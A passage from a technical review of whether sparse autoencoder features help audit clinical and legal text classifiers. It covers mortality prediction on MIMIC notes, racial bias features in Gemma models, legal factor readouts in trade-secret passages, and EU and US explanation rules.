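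Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people notice such faults when nobody has told them what to look for. They used image classifiers and older kinds of explanation, so their results apply to SAE features only by analogy. They planted the faults themselves, so they knew which classifiers were faulty. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the youngest children in the training data. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "youngest" more than 85 percent of the time.

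They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw one of three explanations: a map of the pixels that mattered most, a score for how much the classifier depended on certain concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the answer. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that there might be spurious signals.

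Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that a classifier relied on a spurious signal. Even with it, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible, such as a tag or a striped pattern, rather than a blurred background. In separate tests without participants, the pixel maps sometimes pointed to a spurious signal that the classifier wasn't using. Adebayo and colleagues also cite five earlier studies, including one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, as evidence that practitioners and researchers struggle to find spurious signals with explanations. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, using a different measure, that some explanations may reveal unknown signals.

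SAE features might do better, because the concept scores worked only for concepts the user had thought to test, whereas an SAE could list "template heading" without anyone asking for it. A phrase is also easier to question than a coloured patch on an image. But the doctor still has to realise that the heading is a problem, and the participants who received no warning failed at a similar step. None of the SAE studies described here randomly assigned people to search for faults with or without features, so the size of any benefit to doctors or developers is unknown.

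### Why an empty search proves little

If an audit finds a suspicious feature, the developers can test the suspicion. For example, if the feature responds to a heading in the notes, they can delete the heading, run the classifier again and see whether its predictions change. They have no such test when an audit finds nothing, so how much that result should reassure them depends on how likely the search was to find a fault.

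Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a classifier has a serious fault, and that auditors wrongly flag 10 percent of sound classifiers. The table shows how that chance changes after the audit, before any further tests.

| Share of faulty classifiers that the audit flags | Chance of a fault if it flags one | Chance of a fault if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 68% | 19% |
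| 90% | 79% | 5% |

In the top row, auditors flag faulty classifiers no more often than sound ones, so neither result is evidence about whether a classifier is faulty. Participants in the dog breed study who had no warning seem to have performed close to this level. Even when auditors catch half of all faults, a classifier they don't flag still has a 19 percent chance of being faulty.

An audit of SAE features can miss a fault, such as reliance on a heading, because the dictionary has no feature for the heading, the feature has a misleading label, or the information is in the reconstruction error. The classifier may also rely on twenty weak features, none of which appears at the top of the list. Even when the right feature is there with an accurate label, the reader may not know the ward well enough to recognize the fault.

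A hospital can estimate how many faults its auditors miss by planting some, as Adebayo and colleagues did. It could copy its patient notes, add an invented heading to the notes of patients who died, train a classifier on the altered copy, and give the classifier to auditors who don't know what has changed. If they find 12 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate for planted faults is probably between 39 and 78 percent. Their rate for real faults could well be lower, because people can only plant the kinds of faults they have thought of.

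## What has been shown on clinical text?

Much of the evidence so far comes from non-clinical text, such as news and toxic messages. The most direct test on hospital notes is of CAST, Mu and Chen's method of subtracting formatting features from a model's activations before training the layers above. They used 49,832 discharge notes from 39,705 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database built from the records of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. About 1,830 of the notes belong to patients who died within 30 days of leaving the hospital. The data exclude patients who died in the hospital or went to a hospice.

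### How CAST compares with simpler methods

Mu and Chen tested CAST on two clinical language models, Clinical-Longformer and ClinicalBERT. This ClinicalBERT is not the 2019 readmission model of the same name. They inserted the SAE at layer 8 or layer 11. One baseline is ordinary fine-tuning of the layers above the SAE. Another deletes the known artefacts from the notes before training. The table gives the AUC of each method.

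| Model and layer | Fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka | SAE probe, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 | 0.827 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.778 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.815 |

With ClinicalBERT at layer 11, CAST raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artefacts from the text raised it to 0.855, nearly 90 percent of the same gain. Mu and Chen also tried four other combinations of dictionary size and sparsity for CAST at this layer, which gave AUCs between 0.850 and 0.854, slightly below text deletion. In the other three rows, however, text deletion did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so a hospital couldn't rely on it as a substitute for CAST.

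CAST did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in three of the eight comparisons, all with Clinical-Longformer. Mu and Chen resampled the test notes to see which differences could be due to chance. CAST's AUC was significantly higher in four comparisons and significantly lower in one (Matryoshka at layer 11 of Clinical-Longformer). In a separate test at layer 4, CAST had the higher AUC in all four comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.012.

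These results are less certain than the resampling suggests. Mu and Chen trained every model with a single random seed, so their tests account for chance in the choice of test patients but not in training. They also trained only the layers above the SAE in the fine-tuned baseline, so a hospital that fine-tuned the whole model might get a better classifier than any in that column.

The SAE probe is the only arrangement in the table with an exact list of contributions, but its AUC was lower than fine-tuning's in every comparison, by 0.006 to 0.077 including the Matryoshka versions. Long notes also caused a problem for pooling. A note of 5,000 tokens with 64 active features per token has 320,000 active entries spread over 8,192 features, an average of about 39 each. Nearly every feature is therefore present somewhere in the note, so a binarised vector is almost all ones, and a doctor who asked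 which features were present would get most of the dictionary. Mu and Chen had to drop the binarising step for the dictionaries where this happened.

CAST's clearest benefit was to the predicted probabilities, with a significantly better Brier score than the baseline in seven of the eight comparisons. Better probabilities probably also explain its higher F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5, because none of the F1 gains was significant once each classifier had a threshold tuned on separate data. The probabilities are still poor. The best CAST classifier has an expected calibration error of 0.13, and its Brier score of 0.051 is worse than the score of about 0.035 from predicting the average death rate for every patient. A hospital could rescale the probabilities on its own data, but it could do the same for a classifier without an SAE.

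GPT-4, with no training on the task, had an F1 of 0.324. No CAST classifier in the main comparison beat that at a threshold of 0.5, though one reached 0.341 with a tuned threshold. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Mu and Chen didn't test the stronger general models released since.

### Whether CAST removed a shortcut

The natural test of CAST would use notes from a hospital with different templates, but Mu and Chen had none. They did run their trained classifiers on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, an older database with different templates and a different version of the records system. CAST's best AUC was higher than fine-tuning's in three of four settings, and its best-calibrated version beat fine-tuning in all four. But MIMIC-III comes from the same hospital and supplied 120,000 of the 200,000 notes used to train the SAEs. Mu and Chen acknowledge that this isn't a test of distribution shift.

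In one experiment, Mu and Chen suppressed equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features in ClinicalBERT. Performance improved when they suppressed the artefacts and fell when they suppressed the mortality-related features. The choice of features therefore matters, and the labels must be at least roughly right on average.

The improvement is a little puzzling, though, because removing a real shortcut should lower performance on test notes that share it, as it did for Bricken and colleagues. The artefacts may have been mostly noise, and the classifier may have overfitted less without them. That would still be useful, but CAST was designed to provide a different benefit, and only testing on notes from elsewhere could show whether it provides both.

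### Labels without doctors

Mu and Chen used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to label each feature based on the ten passages that activated it most strongly and to judge whether the feature was related to mortality.

The three labelling runs gave the same answer about artefacts for 88 to 93 percent of features, and about mortality for 83 to 88 percent. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.71 and 0.81. These figures measure only how consistently one model answers when given the same passages. Two doctors might agree less often, or agree that the model is wrong. No clinician checked the labels, which Mu and Chen list as a limitation of the study.

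The labelling model also classed between 71 and 80 percent of all features as related to 30-day mortality. That seems high for a dictionary that has to represent everything in a hospital note, including medication schedules and follow-up appointments. The instructions named the prediction task, which may have biased the model towards labelling features as related. CAST never suppresses a feature labelled mortality-related in any of the three runs, so overly broad labelling would leave many doubtful features in place.

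### Reading the feature list critically

After training, Mu and Chen used gradient attribution to find which features the ClinicalBERT classifiers relied on. They averaged each feature's attribution over the notes where it was active. The table shows some results for layer 11 from two types of SAE. A positive number means the feature pushes the prediction towards death.

| Label | Average attribution | Text that activates it |
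|---|---|---|
| Soft abdomen | +0.21 | A normal abdominal examination |
| Palliative care | +0.18 | A second round of palliative chemotherapy |
| COPD exacerbation | +0.15 | Temperature above 101.5, worsening pain, drainage |
| Improvement of clinical conditions | +0.09 | A sore area that has improved since admission |
| Acute kidney failure | +0.02 | (no example given) |
| Major surgical or invasive procedures | −0.12 | The heading "major surgical or invasive procedure:" |
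| Discharge mentions | −0.18 | (no example given) |
| Walks independently | −0.29 | "activity status: ambulatory - independent" |

The paper's main text gives a shorter list and describes its positive features as clinically plausible. That list includes acute kidney failure, which has an attribution of only 0.02, but omits the soft abdomen, which has the largest positive attribution and appears only in an appendix. A soft abdomen is a normal finding, so it's hard to see why it should predict death. Perhaps doctors record the abdominal examination more fully in sicker patients. The labelling model also gave this feature the diagnostic code for *abnormal* bowel sounds.

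The label "COPD exacerbation" is probably wrong. COPD is a chronic lung disease, but the example text mentions fever, pain and drainage, and reads like standard advice to surgical patients about when to call the hospital. The appendix describes the same feature more loosely, as worsening or new symptoms. A doctor who saw only the label would think the classifier had noticed a serious lung problem.

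"Palliative care" is accurate and predictive, but it records a decision that doctors have already made. Doctors who have stopped trying to cure a patient's cancer already know that she may die soon. The useful alarms are for patients whose doctors expect them to recover. Mu and Chen don't report how well CAST does on notes that never mention palliative treatment, and its AUC on those notes could be considerably lower.

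Some formatting also seems to remain after the suppression. The feature for major procedures is active on a section heading, which is the kind of signal CAST was built to remove. "Discharge mentions" is one of the strongest features in the main list, although all of these notes are discharge notes. The feature for walking independently is harder to judge. Being able to walk is good evidence that a patient will survive, but the example comes from a standard line in this hospital's template. At a hospital whose doctors write "up and about with no help", the feature might be inactive on patients who walk independently.

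This list let an outside reader find several likely faults in a few minutes, which is a point in its favour. But the reader could not have found most of them from the labels in the main text without the examples and the appendix.

### Why most alarms would still be false

Even an accurate list of features can't change the arithmetic of a rare outcome. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of the patients who die (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 percent of those who survive (its specificity). If 3.7 percent of patients die, the share of alarms that are correct is

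$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.037}{0.80 \times 0.037 + 0.10 \times 0.963} = 0.235$$

In a group of 10,000 patients, a hypothetical classifier flags 296 of the 370 who die and 963 of the 9,630 who survive. Fewer than one in four of its alarms are correct, however readable its features are. Its F1 of 0.36 is higher than any in Mu and Chen's results, so a real classifier would probably do worse. On a ward where only 1 percent of patients die, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about one alarm in 13 correct.

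Explanations could help if they let doctors recognise false alarms. If doctors could dismiss half of the 963 false alarms by reading the features, and wrongly dismissed only 5 percent of the correct ones, the share of correct alarms would rise to 37 percent. But many false alarms will have sensible explanations. If a patient with metastatic cancer and failing kidneys survives for 60 days, her alarm is false, but her list of features looks just like that of a patient who dies after 20. Mu and Chen didn't test whether doctors can tell such cases apart, so it's unknown how much of this improvement is achievable.

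### Race in discharge notes

A feature list may also not reveal that a prediction depends on a patient's race. Mu and Chen acknowledge that the features they suppress could carry demographic information. They recommend checking results for different groups of patients but haven't yet done so. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied the problem directly in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, using notes from the same Boston hospital.

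One study ran two Gemma 2 models and their Gemma Scope SAEs on discharge notes of patients recorded as Black or white, and trained a probe on the SAE features to predict the patient's recorded race. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature responds to references to African Americans. On its own, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It was also active on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

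Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affects the models' answers by strengthening it while asking each model whether the patients in 500 summaries of hospital stays might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations for their answers mentioned race as a reason, so in this experiment the SAE revealed an influence that the explanations left out.

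The size of the effect calls for some caution because Ahsan and Wallace chose how much to strengthen the feature partly by how many "yes" answers this produced, as long as the text stayed fluent. The experiment shows that the association exists in the model and can change its answers, but not how often it does so when the feature isn't artificially strengthened.

Removing the bias was much harder than finding it. Ablation worked fairly well when the models were asked to invent a patient with a given condition. It reduced the share of invented cocaine users who were Black from 88 to 46 percent, compared with 64 percent when the researchers instead asked the model to avoid stereotypes. They then tried more realistic yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's notes suggest a risk of uterine fibroids, changing only whether the notes described the patient as Black or white. Race shifted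 the answers on all five combinations of task and model. The largest shift, on fibroids, would raise the probability of a "yes" from 50 to 62 percent.

Ablating seven to nine race features made no difference to this racial gap on three of the five and reduced it slightly on the other two. The gap on fibroids fell by only about a tenth. Simply instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap on four of the five, although it overcorrected on cocaine abuse. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that on realistic tasks, information about race may be spread across clinical features. If so, an auditor who finds no race feature in a list still has to check by other means whether "cocaine use" is partly a proxy for race.

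They also found that labels written for general text can be badly wrong on clinical text. A feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements, and another labeled as being about highway development was active on blood vessels and dialysis, apparently because of words like "bypass". New labels based on clinical text made much more sense. A hospital that downloads a public SAE with its labels should expect to rewrite many of them.

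### Medical coding and drug reactions

Before CAST, *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) applied SAEs to medical coding, the task of assigning standard diagnosis and billing codes to a patient's notes. The usual explanation for a predicted code highlights the words with the highest attention weights, but these can be unhelpful, such as "and" for the code for an infected surgical wound. A token's activation also contains information from the words around it, so Wu and colleagues used an SAE to find features in the highlighted tokens' activations. In the activation for "and", they found a feature related to wounds that fail to heal.

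Wu and colleagues tested this on thousands of highlighted words such as "and" and "the". For 91 percent of the words, the predicted code was among the ten codes most affected by at least one of the word's strongest features, compared with 37 percent for random directions. This is good evidence that the features are linked to the model's predictions, but weak evidence about whether people can understand the features, which the researchers tested separately.

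For that test, a doctor and a medical scientist in training saw five passages at a time and had to pick out the one chosen at random from four that strongly activated the same feature. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. They found the intruder for 49 percent of the features from one type of SAE and 56 percent from another, compared with 44 percent for random directions. With about 100 features per method, both differences from random directions could be due to chance. The SAE features were strongly connected to the codes, but not clearly easier for experts to recognise than random directions. These were small, early SAEs with 6,144 features. The medical dictionaries trained since may be better, but their developers have mostly evaluated them with automatic label scores.

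In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) used SAE probes to predict whether a drug causes kidney injury, liver injury, a heart attack or bleeding in the gut. The input was only the drug's name, so the study tests what Gemma 2 has learned about well-known drugs rather than whether it can read a patient's notes. On 399 pairs of drugs and reactions, the probes had AUCs from 0.90 to 0.96. Small neural networks trained on the raw activations did about equally well.

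Some of this success may come from spelling. Related drugs often have similar names, such as ibuprofen and ketoprofen, and tend to cause the same reactions. If one was in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe could get the test drug right just by recognising the ending of its name. Berkowitz and colleagues don't report a test that keeps related drugs in the same part of the data.

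The features are less reassuring than the AUCs. In a brief manual check, only 46.6 percent had anything to do with science. One feature in the kidney injury probe was labeled "references to footwear or ankle attributes". Berkowitz and colleagues speculate that it reflects conditions affecting mobility or circulation, which matter for kidney health. But the label could equally be poor, like the one about vehicle repairs, or the feature's link to kidney injury could be a coincidence, since the dictionary has 131,072 features and each reaction has only about 100 drugs. It's easy to invent a medical reason for almost any feature once it appears in an accurate classifier, and a busy doctor might do so too.

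### Answers that change with the wording

Doctors describe the same facts in different words, so a classifier's answer shouldn't depend on the phrasing. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured how often rephrasing a question changes the answers of models that interpret chest X-rays. The benchmark has 26,850 questions with 92,856 paraphrases, all written and checked by language models. Across nine models, 3 to 37 percent of paraphrases reversed the answer. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether the X-ray shows a pneumothorax but "no" when asked whether there is radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung, which is the same thing.

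Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of MedGemma 4B's sensitivity to paraphrasing to a single SAE feature that responds to formal language. The feature's strength was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", and the model was less likely to answer "yes" when the feature was active. They collected 158 cases in which a paraphrase had changed the answer, and in each they removed the change in the feature's strength that came with the paraphrase. This moved the model's scores about 45 percent of the way back on average and restored the original answer in 23 cases.

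Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the rate of reversals from 15.6 to 10.8 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Suppressing another feature of similar strength had almost no effect. But rewriting every question in one standard form reduced the rate to 12.4 percent and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. As with race, changing the wording achieved much of what the SAE did or more, although here combining the two worked best, reducing the rate to 9.2 percent.

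These models look at images, so the rates don't carry over to classifiers of discharge notes, though the risk probably does. A feature for formal writing might never look important enough to appear in a list of clinical reasons, yet it could still tip a borderline prediction. Rewording a sample of notes would help reveal this, but Sadanandan and Behzadan warn that a model can also give consistent answers because it ignores the evidence. MedGemma 27B reversed its answers less often than the smaller model, but it gave the same answer to 85 percent of questions when they replaced the X-ray with a blank image.

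### From research data to patients

All of these studies used existing datasets. None ran a classifier on new patients as they came through a hospital, or measured whether seeing the features helped doctors make better decisions. The only medical professionals who judged features were the two in the coding study, who looked for intruders and did not use the features to treat patients.

The studies also cover very few hospitals. Those on mortality, race and coding all use MIMIC notes from the same hospital in Boston, so they share its patients, templates and documentation habits. Mu and Chen call CAST "research-stage" and say that finding clinically useful thresholds will require prospective evaluation, with clinicians assessing the feature lists.

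## What has been shown on legal text?

There is much less evidence on legal text than on clinical text. As of October 2026, only one published study seems to have applied SAEs to legal text. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested whether SAE features can detect 26 fact patterns that lawyers use to argue trade-secret cases, but did not try to predict who wins. Legal experts had defined these patterns long before anyone trained an SAE, so Zhang and Ashley could judge the features by a standard that the clinical studies lacked.

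### Factors as an expert standard

A trade secret is confidential business information, such as a formula or a list of suppliers. Its owner can sue someone who obtains it by improper means. CATO, a program from the 1990s for teaching legal argument, describes these disputes with 26 *factors*. Each factor is a typical pattern of facts that gives a court a reason to find for one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) lists thirteen for each side and traces most of them to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. These are six of the 26:

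| Factor | Fact pattern | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | The defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to defect with the information | Plaintiff |
| F4 | The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff |
| F6 | The plaintiff adopted concrete security measures | Plaintiff |
| F19 | The plaintiff adopted no security measures | Defendant |
| F16 | Someone could learn the information by reverse engineering | Defendant |
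| F25 | The defendant actually reverse-engineered the information | Defendant |

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) formalises the rules lawyers follow when they use factors to argue about precedents. Suppose a defendant cites a case won by an earlier defendant who had reverse-engineered a product. If the new defendant did no reverse engineering, the plaintiff can point to the missing factor as a *distinction*, a difference that makes the precedent a poor guide. The defendant can *downplay* the distinction by pointing to another fact that serves the same purpose, such as having developed its product independently. A distinction is *significant* if the plaintiff can emphasise it and the defendant can't downplay it.

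Most SAE labels have no comparable standard. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for public SAEs, gives two labels for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini described the feature as "terms related to legal decisions and outcomes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 described it as phrases about any outcome or situation that favours a particular party, which would include a football result. Testing the feature on football reports would show which label fits better, but a lawyer could not learn from either label what the feature *ought* to detect. A factor is defined in advance, so experts can mark texts against the definition before anyone looks at a feature.

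### What a few features could detect

Real cases usually contain several factors. To study each factor separately, Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each expressing one factor. A second model checked every passage against the definitions of all 26 factors, and a third settled disagreements. They kept a passage only if the models confirmed its factor and found no others, apart from any that follow from it. This gave them 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 with none, which they split about evenly between training and testing.

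A human auditor judged 220 passages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the labels on 217, so the labels seem reliable for these passages. But the filter had already removed any passage whose factor the models couldn't confirm, and lawyers spend much of their time arguing about doubtful facts. The audit also doesn't show how often experts would agree with each other.

The researchers ran the passages through three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, and applied public SAEs at three layers of each. They averaged each feature's activation over each passage. For each factor, they ranked the features by how well they separated the training passages, then fitted a logistic regression on the top one or five. They call these small SAE probes *readouts*. The table gives the average AUC over the 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

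| Input to the readout | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| One selected feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five selected features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Probes on the full activation did better still, with an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor at its best layer. Some factors need more than one feature. For F14, where the defendant used materials under confidentiality restrictions, the best single feature had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on the model, and five features raised this to about 0.97.

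A list of five features is short enough for a lawyer to read, which is an advantage over the thousands in Mu and Chen's SAE probes. But an AUC of 0.95 is less impressive when the factor is rare, and each factor appears in only about 135 of the 3,961 test passages. An average passage that has the factor ranks below about 190 passages that don't when one feature is used, and below about 50 when five are used. Zhang and Ashley don't report precision or recall, but they recommend that later studies do.

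They also checked whether the choice of features depends on the training passages. For Qwen3-8B, they resampled the passages three times, selected five features each time, and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of features they shared divided by the number of distinct features in both combined. They counted a factor as stable if the average overlap was at least 0.6, which in practice means that most pairs of selections share at least four of their five features. Of the 26 factors, 22 met this threshold. For the other four, ten resamples produced only eight or nine different features per factor, and the AUC stayed high. This is good evidence that the selection is stable with a fixed SAE, but not that it is stable across SAEs trained from different seeds.

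### What the test passages leave open

A classifier that only counts words and pairs of adjacent words also had a near-perfect AUC on the test passages. The wording alone was enough to identify the factors, so the SAE features may respond to that wording rather than to the legally relevant facts. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this. Three of the four example passages they print for F19, in which the plaintiff took no security measures, mention "a shared drive with no access controls". A feature for that phrase would do well on this test but would miss a passage about a company that left its drawings on a table in the lobby.

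One proposed test uses passages that keep the wording but change the facts, for example by making the security measures belong to someone other than the plaintiff. A feature that is equally active on both versions responds to the topic but not the legal factor.

Judicial opinions would be a harder test, because they are long, report disputed facts and often contain several factors. Averaging could also fail on them. If a feature has a strength of 4 on 25 tokens, its average is about 1.7 in a passage of 60 tokens but only 0.01 in an opinion of 10,000. A readout trained on short passages would probably miss the factor unless applied to the opinion paragraph by paragraph. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a suitable collection of 172 real trade-secret cases in which legal experts had labelled the factors. Zhang and Ashley name full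 opinions and case files as the next step.

They also didn't remove or strengthen any feature, so their results show what can be read from the activations, not what the models use. The closest experiment on what models use tested neurons rather than features. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each neuron in seven open models contributed to correct answers, then switched off the top 0.5 percent. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US law fell from 71 percent to 0.2 percent, while switching off the same number of random neurons made no difference.

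Those neurons clearly matter, but perhaps not for legal reasoning. Guessing would score far above 0.2 percent, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. In both Qwen3 models, switching off the neurons for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others, including mathematics and translation. The evidence is better for three of the other models, which mostly kept their ability to do unrelated tasks. Onami and colleagues also found that the neurons for Chinese, US and Swiss legal questions overlapped a good deal, which suggests some of them are used for legal questions from more than one country.

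Other studies explain legal classifiers through their input words. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), for instance, examines models that decide whether a sentence in a judicial opinion overrules earlier law. Such work can show which words influenced an answer, but it doesn't test whether SAE features make a legal classifier trustworthy.

### One feature for two legal questions

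In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 at layer 7 is the best single feature for both "could be reverse-engineered" (F16) and "was reverse-engineered" (F25). A lawyer who saw it labelled "reverse engineering" would probably find the label accurate and the feature relevant, even though the two facts bear on different legal questions.

*Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) explains that information isn't a trade secret if competitors can readily ascertain it by proper means, such as buying a product and taking it apart. Parties often dispute how easy this has to be, and for whom. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *00-1681 U.S. v. Lange* (2002) reports a case in which the defendant argued that anyone could buy an aircraft part, measure it and copy it. The prosecutor replied that the public is unable to reverse-engineer an aircraft brake assembly.

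According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), an owner can't enforce a trade secret against someone who discovered it by reverse engineering. Thomson Reuters (2024) reports that trial courts reject the defence that a defendant "could have" reverse-engineered the information when he actually used improper means. Weintraub Tobin's *Trade Secrets and “Susceptibility” to Reverse Engineering* describes a defendant who testified that with billions of dollars one can reverse-engineer possibly everything. The court didn't consider this testimony enough to decide the case in the defendants' favour without a trial.

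In one hypothetical dispute over the design of a valve, the defendant bought a valve, took it apart and measured it. In another, an engineer could have done the same with some effort, but the defendant bribed an employee for the drawings. If feature 20148 has the same average strength on both descriptions, each one-feature readout gives both disputes the same probability, because that strength is its only input.

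A classifier that relied on this feature would give the briber the same defence as the honest buyer. The explanation would still look sound, because both texts discuss reverse engineering, which is a recognised defence, and ablation would confirm that the feature changed the score. If the defendant cited a precedent in which the winner had reverse-engineered the product, the classifier would also record F25 in both cases and miss the plaintiff's argument that they differ.

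The AUC barely reflects this. A passage in which the defendant reverse-engineered the product also satisfies F16, so Zhang and Ashley's rules presumably exclude it from the negative examples for F16. Passages about F16 do count as negatives in the test for F25, but they make up only about 3.5 percent of the negatives. A feature that separated F25 perfectly from everything else but could only guess between F25 and F16 would still have an AUC of about 0.98, compared with 0.951 for feature 20148.

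The same arithmetic suggests that the full activation does contain the difference. Its AUC for F25 is at least 0.998, which would be impossible if it confused the two factors that badly. It must rank a passage about actual reverse engineering above one about mere possibility at least nine times in ten, though it may do so from the wording. The difference is therefore lost when the activation is reduced to one feature. Five features might recover it, but the reported averages don't show whether they do.

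Which factors share a feature also varies from model to model. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, factors F16 and F25 have different best features, but in each model a single feature is the best readout for both "available from public sources" and "the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum". Zhang and Ashley regard shared features as something to investigate, and propose checking whether a model that confuses two factors in its answers relies on the same feature for both. A simple first test would use only passages about the two factors.

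### Causes of a prediction and reasons for a decision

The valve example depends on the difference between causes and reasons. A *cause* of a prediction is anything in the text or the model whose removal would change the prediction. A *reason* that a court can weigh is a fact that the law treats as favouring one side, and that the other side can deny, distinguish or outweigh. For example, a plaintiff can accept that the defendant reverse-engineered a product but reply that the defendant stole it first. According to Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials*, reverse-engineering a stolen product is still misappropriation. Ablation can identify causes, but whether a cause is also a reason depends on the law.

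Many facts that help predict a court's decision are not legal reasons for it. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a model with 98 inputs, including the type of document and the type of defendant. If large companies win more often, perhaps because they can afford better lawyers, the type of defendant would help predict outcomes. But a lawyer could not ask a court to find for a company on the grounds that companies usually win. An SAE feature for corporate names might help a legal classifier in the same way, and an accurate feature list would show that it pushed the prediction towards the defendant. That would be useful to someone auditing the classifier, but it would not give the plaintiff a legal reason why she was likely to lose.

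A nondisclosure agreement in the text is a good reason for a decision, but it doesn't explain a prediction that depends on something else.

Even a feature that is both a cause and a reason can have the wrong weight. Logistic regression adds the same amount for a given feature strength whatever else the text contains. But in the rules that Zhang and colleagues formalise, a factor that only weakly supports a legal conclusion has no effect if the other side has a factor that bears on it strongly. A contribution of +0.9 therefore doesn't measure how much weight a court should give the feature.

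A correct list of factors doesn't settle the argument either. Zhang and colleagues gave language models 253 pairs of cases, already reduced to factors, and asked for every significant distinction. The models got between 11 and 34 percent of the answers exactly right. Newer models may do much better, since these date from 2025 and the scoring gave no credit for nearly complete answers. But these models already had every factor correctly identified, which is as much as an ideal SAE readout would provide.

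Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, test without an SAE whether the causes of a legal model's judgments are also legal reasons for them. They measure how combinations of phrases in a case influence the model's judgment, even when it looks correct, and compare those influences with human knowledge of the field. Lawyers could do the same with SAE features by marking each feature that ablation shows to matter as a legal reason, a stand-in for one, or irrelevant. For feature 20148, they would also have to read the text to decide which of the two reasons it stands for.

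## What do medical and legal rules ask of an explanation?

Suppose a patient's discharge note activates only two features from the worked example, "acute kidney failure" and "walks independently", so her predicted risk of death is 12 percent. The hospital follows up only patients above 20 percent, so she gets no follow-up. When she asks why, the hospital tells her that acute kidney failure raised her risk and independent walking lowered it.

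The patient in the original example had the same two features plus the template heading, which raised the risk to 31 percent and led to a follow-up. The hospital could truthfully give both patients the same explanation, even though it made opposite decisions about them. Whether that explanation is good enough depends on who receives it and what they need to do with it, and the rules differ considerably on both.

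| Rule | Who has to explain | To whom | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation using the personal data | The person affected | Contesting the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | The developer | The hospital or court using the system | Using and overseeing it properly |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The hospital or court | The person affected | Understanding the system's role in the decision |
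| US guidance on clinical decision support | The developer | The doctor | Checking the basis of a recommendation |
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Whoever prepares the report for sentencing | The judge | Treating a risk score with caution |
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | The party offering AI evidence | The judge and the other side | Deciding whether the evidence is reliable enough |

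None of these texts mentions SAEs or a model's internal features, so applying the texts to a feature list requires interpretation.

### A right to contest an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 15, a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 22, she can usually also contest the decision, give her own view and ask for a human to intervene.

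In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how much information counts as meaningful. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it sent her actually suggested very good credit.

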